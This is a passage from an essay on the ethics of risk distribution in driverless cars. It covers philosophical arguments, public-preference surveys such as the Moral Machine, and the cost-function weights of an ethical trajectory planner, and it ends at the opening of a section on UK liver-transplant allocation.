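In Thoma's main example, a driverless car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road, while a car with two people in it comes up from behind in the right lane. If the driverless car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that the other car hits it and both people in that car die. Thoma stipulates that the driverless car's own passenger is safe either way, so self-interest does not affect the choice.

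Staying in the lane causes 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes causes 0.002, so a car built in the usual way would change lanes. AI designers generally aim for the best average result, which makes a system "risk neutral", meaning it ignores how widely the possible results are spread. People often care about the spread. Many would take £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Part of the reason is that the first £100 is more useful than the next, but this can't explain caution about lives if every life counts the same. Thoma expects that many drivers would stay in the lane, even with time to reflect, to rule out killing two people. She thinks this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

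Over 100,000 such cases, always staying in the lane would kill about 300 people, and always changing lanes would kill about 200. If the cases are independent, the chance that changing lanes turns out deadlier overall is about 1 in 10,000. Thoma concludes that caution is unreasonable for a regulator who has to settle this many cases at once.

The example may be too favourable to the careful driver. Staying in the lane exposes the person at the roadside to three times the risk that changing lanes would pose to either person in the other car. A rule that protects whoever is in most danger would therefore favour changing lanes too. The only support for staying is a wish to avoid two deaths in one crash, or perhaps a reluctance to intervene.

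Thoma's other example is more convincing. A rescue centre can save one person for certain, or send its team to another accident where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Saving the one person seems reasonable. Over 100 such choices, though, the gamble would save 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma adds that a risk-neutral centre would gamble even if the chance of saving the three were only 34%, because it would still save 1.02 lives on average. But at 34%, the gamble would save fewer people than the certain option about 46% of the time over 100 choices, and it would take roughly 27,000 choices to bring that down to 1%. A large carmaker can rely on averages in a way that one rescue centre can't, so Thoma's argument for risk neutrality depends on how many decisions the designer controls.

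### The costs of each standpoint

If cars act for their users rather than for everyone, more people will almost certainly die overall. Thoma nevertheless gives reasons to accept this. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and a liberal society often handles such disagreements by leaving the decision to individuals. Users are also more directly involved in the harm than designers are. They choose to use the car, they may be inside it when it crashes, and they have to live with the memory. It seems unfair to hold them responsible for a choice they would never have made.

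On the other hand, designers settle thousands of cases at once, and to act on behalf of each user they would have to ignore deaths they could foresee. But if cars are designed from this standpoint, they will sometimes do things that even a thoughtful driver would reject. It also gives companies and governments control over matters that individuals used to decide.

Designers and users also cannot easily share the responsibility. Designers can say they were only following their customers' wishes if cautious cars kill more people in total, and users can say they would have taken the safe option if risk-neutral cars gamble and save nobody.

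The argument from disagreement seems weak when the risk falls on strangers. Thoma points out that overriding someone's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. A passenger who is safe either way has no obvious claim to decide which other people are put in danger. The claim is much stronger when the risk is mostly the passenger's own, as when they choose a speed on an empty road.

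### Letting the passenger choose

Some authors want passengers to decide even when other people's lives are at stake. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. In a crash that must kill either the passenger or somebody else, the altruistic car sacrifices its passenger and the egoistic car sacrifices the other person. The impartial car minimises the number of deaths.

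They also describe a continuous version, because real crashes are uncertain. The passenger divides a weight of 1 between their own life and a third party's. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the option with the lower score. The first row below shows how an impartial car would handle the situation in the third row.

| Weight on passenger | Weight on third party | Chance passenger dies if car swerves | Chance third party dies if it doesn't | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | Result |
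|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and they leave each country to decide how much selfishness to allow. They expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. They defend the dial partly on legal grounds, since the law may excuse a driver who saves her own life but not a programmer who was never in danger. They also think people would accept driverless cars more readily if they could choose the setting and change it when a child is on board.

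Any legal limit on the dial would make its setting partly compulsory. The dial also has no effect in Thoma's lane-change case, because the passenger is safe and Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths. Thoma notes that a car that truly acted for its user would also need a setting for the user's attitude to risk.

### Why selfish settings can hurt everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued that personal settings would leave everyone worse off, and that the law should impose one setting that minimises the risk of harm in traffic. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone is selfish.

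Suppose everyone in a town spends some time in cars and some time on foot. Using invented figures, say a passenger's yearly risk is 1 in a million if their car has a selfish setting and 3 in a million if it has an impartial one. A pedestrian's yearly risk is 6 in a million if other people's cars are selfish and 1 in a million if they are impartial. The table adds the two risks for one resident.

| Resident's own setting | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else selfish |
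|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 4 | 9 |
| Selfish | 2 | 7 |

The selfish setting always lowers a resident's own risk by 2. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 7 instead of 4, so they all have a reason to vote for a law that takes the choice away.

This argument works only for people who are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. Someone who never walks has a risk of 1 if every car is selfish and 3 if every car is impartial, so they would lose from the law. It would still be a good law, but its justification would have to be fairness to pedestrians, not the passenger's own interest. Thoma adds that the argument doesn't apply to cases like her lane change. In that case, a cautious user gains nothing from coordinating with others, because what other cars do doesn't affect the danger.

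People may also be less selfish than Gogoll and Müller predict. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) had 200 Americans program an imaginary car to hit either a wall, with a 90% risk of serious injury to the driver, or five pedestrians. They told half the participants that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, and the other half that few had. Participants were more likely to choose the wall when told that most people had, but many still chose it when told that few had. Since nobody could be hurt or lose money, and software generated the other players' choices, this is only weak evidence of how people would program a real car.

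*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and compulsory ethics settings and argues that cars should have none. A car might be able to avoid making deliberate choices between victims in an emergency, but its speed and lane position would still divide risk between people.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that people want impartial cars for others and selfish ones for themselves. The researchers ran six online surveys of Americans between June and November 2015, paying each participant 25 cents. The purchase questions used a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

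| People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | The same choice, with between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved the sacrifice to save one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative, or one that would protect you both? | Median 19 for the first, 50 for the second |
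| 267 | How would you divide 100 points between different kinds of programming? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people and 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every version |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government makes it minimise deaths? | Median 21 with the regulation, 59 without it |

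Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. They conclude that if driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a law requiring the cars to be impartial could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying them.

A small drop in sales would be enough to outweigh the extra lives that impartial cars save. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would have 100 road deaths if everyone drove ordinary cars, 20 if everyone had a selfish driverless car and 18 if everyone had an impartial one. If selfish cars made up half the traffic and ordinary cars the rest, there would be 60 deaths. If impartial cars replaced all the selfish ones, there would be 59, but if they made up only 48% of the traffic, there would be almost 61.

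The surveys can't show that sales would fall. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their participants were not necessarily representative, and that opinions recorded so early in the public debate might change. They also asked about purchases right after describing a crash in which the car kills its owner, which few buyers would hear from a dealer. Someone ordering a robotaxi may think more about the price and the wait than about the cost function.

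Some experts share the public's mixed feelings. In *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study, a few specialists in driverless cars favoured protecting the occupants. One thought that human drivers are selfish by nature and that cars should behave the same way. But an engineer who designs a car to be selfish can't be excused by fear, as a frightened driver can.

### Certain death and small risks

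Krügel and Uhl's survey of 1,807 Germans seems more hopeful. Participants positioned a driverless car between two other road users, and 489 of them had to imagine that they were riding in it. These 489 still moved the car from the middle towards the vehicle with fewer people, although this raised their own chance of dying. The move was small, roughly seven steps on a scale of 99 when there were five people on one side and one on the other. Participants who imagined an empty car moved it slightly further, but the difference could easily be chance.

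Krügel and Uhl checked that people had understood the task. In a follow-up with about 100 of the same participants, 92% knew that the middle was safest for the car. But in an earlier version of the paper, from 2022, they reported that 4,104 people started and only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly could continue. They also reported in that version that people who solved a well-known trick question took more account of the number of passengers when the car was empty. Screening out more than half the participants may therefore have made the public look more willing to consider the number of lives at stake than it is.

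Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they risk death than when death is certain, much as someone is more willing to run into a burning building to save a child if they might survive. People who weighed only expected harm would not show this difference. Someone who values their own life four times as much as a stranger's should accept a 1% risk of death to spare five strangers the same risk, and should also accept certain death to save them, because changing both risks equally doesn't change which harm is greater.

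de Melo and colleagues tested something close to this with 94 people. The driver and five pedestrians always faced the same chance of serious injury, which ranged from 10% to 90%. The higher it was, the less often people chose to hit the wall, although the pedestrians outnumbered the driver five to one throughout. In another experiment, with 276 people, participants generally protected the pedestrians when the driver's risk was low, but became less willing to as it rose.

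The size of the risk seems to matter, but it isn't clear why. People may really be willing to accept a small risk to protect others, in which case their answers are a good guide to what they would accept. Or they may treat a very small risk as zero, and would object if they thought about the few passengers in a large fleet who will die because of it.

The contrast with the 2016 surveys is also less sharp than it looks. Krügel and Uhl asked a moral question, where the car should drive, and Bonnefon's participants also answered moral questions generously, even when they imagined themselves in the car. They became selfish when asked what they would buy. Krügel and Uhl did not ask their German participants whether they would pay for a car that drove closer to a truck for someone else's benefit. They recommend repeating the study with participants who lose money whenever "their" car crashes.

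Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to eight countries in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*. They surveyed nearly 11,000 people and found strikingly similar preferences about ordinary traffic risks across countries. This makes it less likely that the German result was peculiar to Germany, but it doesn't establish what people would buy.

### The Moral Machine

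The largest survey, the Moral Machine, asked only about cases in which someone was certain to die. The website showed visitors a driverless car about to kill one of two groups and asked whether it should stay on course or swerve. The groups differed in features such as age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, report that it collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries or regions. The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to save people of higher status.

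Later researchers have reused the Moral Machine's design. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), for example, put its dilemmas to language models. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine* (2025), 34 people showed much the same pattern on the features tested, and preferred to sacrifice passengers rather than pedestrians.

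The main criticism of the Moral Machine experiment is that visitors to its website had to choose a victim. Someone who thought a car should ignore sex had no way to say so, and still had to choose whether it killed the man or the woman. Bigman and Gray found in 2020 that when people could ask for equal treatment, they preferred that cars ignore features such as age and sex. A large sample doesn't fix this problem, because everyone in it answered the same restricted question.

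Paulo and colleagues point out that ignoring personal features doesn't determine what a car should do. It could choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or always stay on course. They offered participants each of these options in turn, in dilemmas about age, status and sex. Participants mainly wanted impartiality, and they found staying on course the most attractive way to achieve it, whereas earlier studies had suggested that people preferred a random choice.

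This is an important correction, but staying on course is less neutral than it sounds. Contissa and colleagues argue that the moral difference between acting and failing to act largely disappears when somebody chooses the car's behaviour in advance. In ordinary driving, a car constantly adjusts its steering and speed, so there may be no course that counts as doing nothing. In Thoma's lane-change case, staying on course kills 300 people instead of 200.

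Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, criticise the Moral Machine for being too much like a game, and ask about everyday driving instead. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. They ran one study with 457 ethicists and another with members of the public. In both, the driver's character had the strongest and most consistent effect on judgments. The ethicists largely agreed, even though they favoured different moral theories.

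Cecchini and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that engineers could build cars around shared judgments. That seems optimistic. People easily agree that a driver who speeds while drunk is worse than one rushing an injured passenger to hospital, but a driverless car has no such motives. Its driving style, such as how sharply it brakes and how closely it follows other cars, is the closest thing it has to a character. The study does suggest that people may judge a car by these habits as well as by its crashes, which surveys about choosing victims can't measure.

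### What public preferences can justify

Krügel and Uhl make the most ambitious case for using such surveys. On one view of ethics, it is acceptable to put people at risk only if they have agreed to it. Krügel and Uhl suggest that if engineers trained a car on the judgments of a representative sample, its behaviour could count as a kind of collective agreement. They add that people judge more fairly in advance than in the moment, so driverless cars could be a way of keeping people to their own principles.

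The second point is a good one, but the full-time cyclist hasn't agreed to a risk just because most survey respondents would put it on her. In the German sample, 78% of participants drove at least twice a week, and nobody was under 18 or over 69. A rule based on their answers would also apply to children walking to school and to pedestrians in their eighties.

The Moral Machine shows that popular preferences can also be unjust. If most people would rather save an executive than a homeless man, we should worry about most people rather than program cars to do as they prefer. People do prefer impartiality when they can choose it, so a better survey might remove such answers, but anyone who calls that survey better is already assuming that impartiality is right. If a later survey found a majority for favouring the rich, few people would conclude that it had become acceptable.

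Preferences have a more modest use. A regulator can consult them to judge whether people are likely to reject a rule, and perhaps whether they have misunderstood it. Preferences can also suggest that something is missing from a theory, as when nearly everyone dislikes its recommendations. Where several rules are defensible, such as minimising total deaths or protecting whoever is in most danger, a public vote seems a fair way to choose between them, provided that voters know roughly how many people would die under each rule and who they would be. The law would still have to limit how much risk the vote could put on cyclists, because a majority of drivers could outvote them.

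## How a driverless car's planner divides risk

Whichever rule a public vote favoured, engineers would still have to turn it into arithmetic for the car's planner, the software that repeatedly chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner meant to divide risk fairly among road users. The code is open source and the main formulas are simple enough to check by hand, so readers can find where the arithmetic favours one person over another.

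### From possible paths to individual risks

The planner first generates many possible paths, with different speeds and positions on the road. It then predicts where every road user it has detected will go. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes a neural network that makes these predictions from a map, the surrounding traffic and up to two seconds of each road user's past positions. For each future moment, the network predicts a road user's possible positions and how likely each one is. The chance of a collision is roughly the total probability of the positions that overlap the space the car would occupy.

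The planner multiplies this chance by the injury the collision would cause to get the person's risk at that moment. It keeps only the highest of these risks along each path, because adding them up would exaggerate the danger. For example, a cyclist might have a 1% chance of being in the car's way at each of five successive moments. Usually the same swerve would put her there each time, so the chance of hitting her is much closer to 1% than to 5%.

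Each path now has one risk figure per person, but the figures leave out some dangers. They account only for uncertainty about the movements of people the car can see. A child hidden behind a parked van has no figure, although *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) had proposed raising the estimated chance of a collision near places the car can't see. The figures also omit collisions between other road users, such as the one between the truck and the stopped car in Berkey's Country Road case.

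### Estimating injuries

The planner rates injury from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. It first estimates how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed:

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two parties, v₁ and v₂ are their speeds, and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is their speed relative to each other. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. She is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Their relative speed is 30 km/h. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

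A second formula converts this change into an injury score, H:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

The result is the probability of an injury that doctors would grade as serious or worse. It follows an S-shaped curve that rises towards 1 as the change in speed increases. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, using separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c₂ depends on which part of a vehicle is hit.

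In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side looked more harmful than impacts on the other side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger seat often isn't. A planner using the records uncorrected would have tended to favor hitting other cars on the passenger side, so the researchers made the curve symmetrical.

They also deliberately left out age, sex and damage to property. The formula doesn't account for helmets, so the planner wouldn't steer towards the motorcyclist for wearing one. The planner also has no information about how many people are in a vehicle. It counts each vehicle as one road user, so a full bus adds no more to the total than a car with only a driver, if both face the same risk. This planner therefore couldn't follow the preference of Krügel and Uhl's German participants, who moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it.

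The curve also never quite reaches zero, even when the speed doesn't change. Geisslinger thinks this is unimportant, because two objects at a standstill do not collide. But in the example above, the car's speed hardly changes when it hits the cyclist. In such crashes the planner probably overestimates the danger to the car's passengers a little, which biases it slightly in their favour.

### Risks the car may not take

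A car that took no risks would never move, so the planner has a maximum acceptable risk. It sorts possible paths into four levels, from worst to best: those the car can't physically follow, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum, and valid ones. It then chooses from the best level that contains any paths. If overtaking two cyclists would exceed the maximum and staying behind them would not, the car must stay behind, however much time overtaking would save.

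If every path exceeds the maximum, the car still has to take one, so it ignores comfort and journey time and picks the path with the lowest risk score. The maximum therefore protects people from unnecessary risks but can't guarantee a limit on their risk in an emergency. If it applied to each person in the four-option case, a maximum of 5 in 1,000 would rule out A and D. A maximum of 3 in 1,000 would rule out all four options, and the car would choose among them as if there were no maximum.

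Geisslinger and colleagues compare this maximum to a speed limit, which already balances risk against the flow of traffic. They leave the value of the maximum to public debate. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a starting point, though they expect people to demand that a machine be considerably safer.

### Adding up the score

The planner then applies its cost function to the remaining paths. The function includes costs for discomfort and lost time, and a cost for risk that combines several principles. The table describes three of these principles. Its last column gives a choice the planner would make if it used only that principle, with examples from Geisslinger and from the 2021 paper by Geisslinger and colleagues.

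| Term | Formula | What it would choose on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | Everyone's risks added together, divided by the number of road users | A 50% chance of injury 1 for one person, over a 50% chance of injury 0.6 for each of two people |
| Equality | The differences between each pair of people's risks added together, divided by the number of pairs | Certain death for two people, over a 1% chance of injury 0.01 for one of them |
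| Worst harm | The highest injury score anyone could suffer, raised to a power | Certain injury of 0.99 for any number of people, over a 1% chance of injury 1 for one person |

The planner multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. In the trolley problem, the equality and worst-harm terms are the same for both tracks, so the car kills one person and spares five if total risk has any weight. If the five would each suffer only an injury of 0.2, total risk is the same on both tracks, and the other two terms make the car hit the five.

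The researchers call the third term maximin, but unlike Leben's algorithm it ignores probabilities, which is why it does so badly in the table. It doesn't affect the choice in the four-option case, because everyone there has at least a small chance of dying under every option, so the worst possible harm is always 1.

Dividing by the number of road users is meant to keep the balance between the terms the same on busy and quiet streets. As a side effect, which the researchers don't discuss, the car will endanger a cyclist more readily when there are more people about, unless the maximum acceptable risk stops it. If overtaking gives one cyclist a risk of 6 in 1,000 and adds nothing to anyone else's, the total-risk term is 2 in 1,000 with three road users in the scene, including the car, and 0.5 in 1,000 with twelve. The equality term shrinks in the same proportion, but the time saved by overtaking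 counts for just as much.

### What the weights decide

The next table shows the total-risk and equality terms for options A to D, in thousandths. Total risk always has a weight of 1, and the last three columns give the cost at different equality weights.

| Option | Total-risk term | Equality term | Cost at 0.1 | Cost at 1 | Cost at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.67 | 3.33 | **3.00** | 6.00 | 9.33 |
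| B | 3.33 | 0.67 | 3.40 | **4.00** | 4.67 |
| C | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | **4.50** |
| D | 3.33 | 5.67 | 3.90 | 9.00 | 14.67 |

The car chooses A if the equality weight is below 0.25, B if it is between 0.25 and 1.75, and C if it is above 1.75. It never chooses D, which has the same total risk as B but divides it much less equally. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 would save two cyclists in every thousand such situations and kill two more passengers and two more drivers. Raising it from 1.7 to 1.8 would make everyone less safe.

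So choosing the weights is the ethical decision. Geisslinger and colleagues say that a social consensus should set them, and that countries or even individuals might want different ones. For their own tests they gave every principle the same weight, which leads to B in this example.

Geisslinger's thesis proposes finding the weights with an online survey of nine questions about two people who face different chances of injury. In a sample question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of an injury of severity 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of an injury of severity 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of an injury of severity 1. The total risk is 0.48 under both options, so it favors neither. The two people's risks differ by 0.48 under A and by only 0.08 under B, but the worst possible injury is 0.6 under A and 1 under B. If the planner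 did not raise the worst harm to a power, anyone who chose A would be giving more weight to worst harm than to equality. The nine answers together narrow down a person's three weights.

This method is neat because it links moral judgments directly to the software, but its sample question uses chances between 20% and 80%, while the risks in ordinary driving are tiny. In de Melo and colleagues' experiments, people became more willing to protect pedestrians as the danger fell. Weights that fit people's answers about large risks may therefore not fit their views about small ones.

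Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they objected that the planner uses some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The first point seems right about Rawls, whose rule was meant for the basic terms of a whole society, not as one item in a weighted sum. The second is true but less damaging. Geisslinger's thesis treats the conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, since each one alone gives absurd answers in some cases. The quality of that compromise still depends on the weights.

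### Counting responsibility

A fourth term gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. Each road user has a responsibility value, r, from 0 to just below 1. In the version in Geisslinger's thesis, the total-risk term multiplies each person's risk by 1 − r, so if r is 0.3, it counts 70% of that person's risk.

The version of the formula in the 2022 preprint divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the amount it subtracts for responsibility. With three road users, a third of each person's risk counts towards the total. If r is 0.5 for one of them, the formula subtracts half of that person's risk, so on these two terms the car improves its score by putting them in more danger. Geisslinger recognises in the thesis that this would amount to punishment, and corrects the formula by dividing both amounts.

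To decide who is responsible, the planner works out everywhere a road user could go while obeying the traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside that area, as when a cyclist rides through a red light, the road user is responsible for avoiding it. The planner also gives motorists a small responsibility value however well they drive, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. A driver who runs into the car in front is also responsible for that collision. The researchers leave the exact values for later work.

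Geisslinger and colleagues cite Kauppinen in support of this term, but the term captures little of his account. The lost marathon runners have no legal right to be on the road, so the planner would assign them the same responsibility as the reckless students. It would treat a small child who ran after a ball the same way. They accept this limitation.

The small responsibility value for motorists is more promising. Kauppinen's and Berkey's arguments together supported a risk of about 4 each for the passenger and the other driver, and 1 for the cyclist. If this division were also an option, it would at best tie with A and B under the total-risk and equality terms alone, at an equality weight of exactly 0.25. But if both motorists have a responsibility value of 0.1, the planner chooses it at any equality weight between 0.1 and 0.3. The planner therefore needs the responsibility term to reflect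 the view that people in cars should carry more of the risk than people on bicycles.

### The simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues did not test the responsibility term, because the other road users in their simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. They ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which took no account of risk.

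Since most risks were close to zero, the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced these risks for everyone compared with the standard planner. The risk to the car was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risk to other people was considerably lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because a collision hurts them more.

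In the simulated crashes, though, total injury to third parties was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes, and they may be right. But the crashes are a more independent test than the risk scores, because a planner built to reduce a risk score will usually reduce it, and that alone doesn't show that fewer people would be hurt.

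TUM (2023), the Munich university where the researchers worked, announced that it would test the software in street traffic with a research vehicle called EDGAR. Other researchers have since used the formulas. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses total-risk and equality costs to train a driving policy.

### Risk from the other person's position

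A driver who can't see a car coming is in more danger from it than one who can. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner ignores this, because it estimates everyone's risk from its own predictions. They are right that the planner doesn't account for what other people can see or expect. They also object that it ignores differences in how badly the two sides of a collision would be hurt. This seems mistaken, since the injury formula gives a cyclist and a car's passenger very different scores for the same crash.

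The planner calculates two risks for each pair of road users. One is the risk to the car, given the uncertainty in its predictions of the other vehicle's movements. The other is the risk to the other vehicle, given how uncertain its driver is likely to be about the car's movements. The planner can minimise the first risk (the egoistic setting), the second (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective), and it balances the result against keeping to its route and speed.

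The settings lead to different driving. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let it pass. In another scenario, the collective car had to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the researchers assumed that the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they assumed that the drivers were less certain.

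The collective setting put the car at slightly more risk than the egoistic setting did, and everyone else at less. It barely slowed the car, which travelled an average of about 52 metres at the T-junctions in either setting. The altruistic car travelled between 46 and 51 metres. It also produced the highest total risk, because it put itself in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective car did. This is some evidence against a rule that always shifts as much risk as possible onto the passenger.

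The results come from a narrow set of situations. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were variations on a single T-junction, 71 were hand-made merges, and only 65 came from recorded traffic. The other vehicles also did not react, so the test left out drivers who would have braked for the egoistic car and reduced the danger it caused.

The hand-set uncertainty levels are a more serious limitation. Good models of what other drivers can predict barely exist yet. The researchers gave every other road user in a scenario the same level, so a driver looking straight at the car would count as no better informed than one with the car in his blind spot. The simulation shows that a car would drive differently if it knew how predictable it was to others, but doesn't test whether it could work this out for each road user.

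### Safety rules instead of weights

Some engineers prefer to give the car rules which ensure that it never causes a crash. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. One of its rules is a minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

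The car behind is travelling at speed v and the vehicle in front at speed u. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the car behind accelerates at a for its whole reaction time, ρ, and then brakes at no less than b. Suppose both are travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h. If the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² for a reaction time of half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind must stay at least 23 metres back.

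If the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this distance will not run into the vehicle in front, a guarantee that a weighted sum of risks does not offer. Investigators can also check afterwards whether the car kept its distance. But somebody has to choose the assumptions, and that choice also divides risk. If engineers assume that the car behind will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance falls to 14 metres. More cars then fit on the road, but the people in front depend on the car behind braking that hard.

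The rules also leave a good deal undecided. A car between a truck and a cyclist might have half a metre to spare after keeping its minimum distance from both. A planner that favours its own passengers could use all of it to move away from the truck every time, without breaking a rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but it gives no way to compare two crashes when the car cannot avoid both. Geisslinger cites early research suggesting that relying only on such models may prioritise avoiding blame over preventing accidents.

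Those who favour simple rules can fairly reply that engineers can build and check them. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that policy on driverless cars needs an engineer's point of view and that braking, not swerving, should be the default in a crash. He also warns that a car designed to minimise crashes could shift danger from its occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. Braking by default in an emergency doesn't prevent that. It seems best to use both methods, with rules to exclude the paths a car must never take and weights to choose among the rest.

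### What companies have made public

Carmakers have said little publicly about the weights in their software. Google's 2014 patent on moving away from trucks doesn't show that any robotaxi does this. The 2021 paper by Geisslinger and colleagues also cites a 2016 magazine report that Mercedes-Benz would program its cars to put their occupants' safety ahead of pedestrians'. Daimler, its parent company at the time, responded that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, but that doesn't establish how much room its cars would leave a cyclist.

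Even a company that published its weights could favour its passengers. Suppose the equality weight in the four-option case is 0.5, so that the car should choose B. If the injury model doubles the passenger's estimated risk under every option, the car will choose A instead, raising the cyclist's risk from 4 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. An outsider could not discover this from the weights alone, and would also need the injury model, the maximum acceptable risk and the value the planner places on time. A car that has learned to drive from examples may have no separate weights to publish.

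Geisslinger and colleagues compare selfish planning to bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, which the European Union banned because they made collisions more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists. An inspector can see a bull bar, but to find a bias in a planner, the inspector would probably have to send the car down the same narrow road many times, with a cyclist on one side and a truck on the other, and measure where it drives.

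## Medical triage: ranking patients and setting alarm levels

Finding out whom a car's planner favours could take many test drives, but the rules for ranking patients are sometimes public. One of the most detailed sets determines who gets a donated liver in the United Kingdom, where there are not enough livers for everyone who needs one.

### The UK's liver score

Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, then introduced a national list and a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, that ranks most of the adults on it. The formula covers livers donated after brain death. A liver from a donor whose heart has stopped still goes to a centre,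 which chooses the patient.

The score is the patient's predicted survival time with the liver on offer minus their predicted survival time without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient that are used in the formula, including age, blood tests and the size of any tumours. It also lists six about the donor and the match, such as the donor's age and whether the blood groups are compatible, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

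Suppose three people are waiting. The figures are invented, and the third and fourth columns count only the next five years because the score doesn't include anything later.

| Patient | Age | Years alive without transplant | Years alive with transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Bill | 64 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
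| Cara | 28 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 29 |

Ann would get the liver if it went to whoever would die soonest. Bill gets it under the UK score. Cara would get it if the aim were to save the most years of life.

The score applies only after several other rules. Super-urgent patients come first, starting with the one who has waited longest. Patients with hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer that mostly affects children, come soon after. If surgeons can divide the liver and a suitable child needs the smaller part, they must divide it, even if an adult needs the whole organ.

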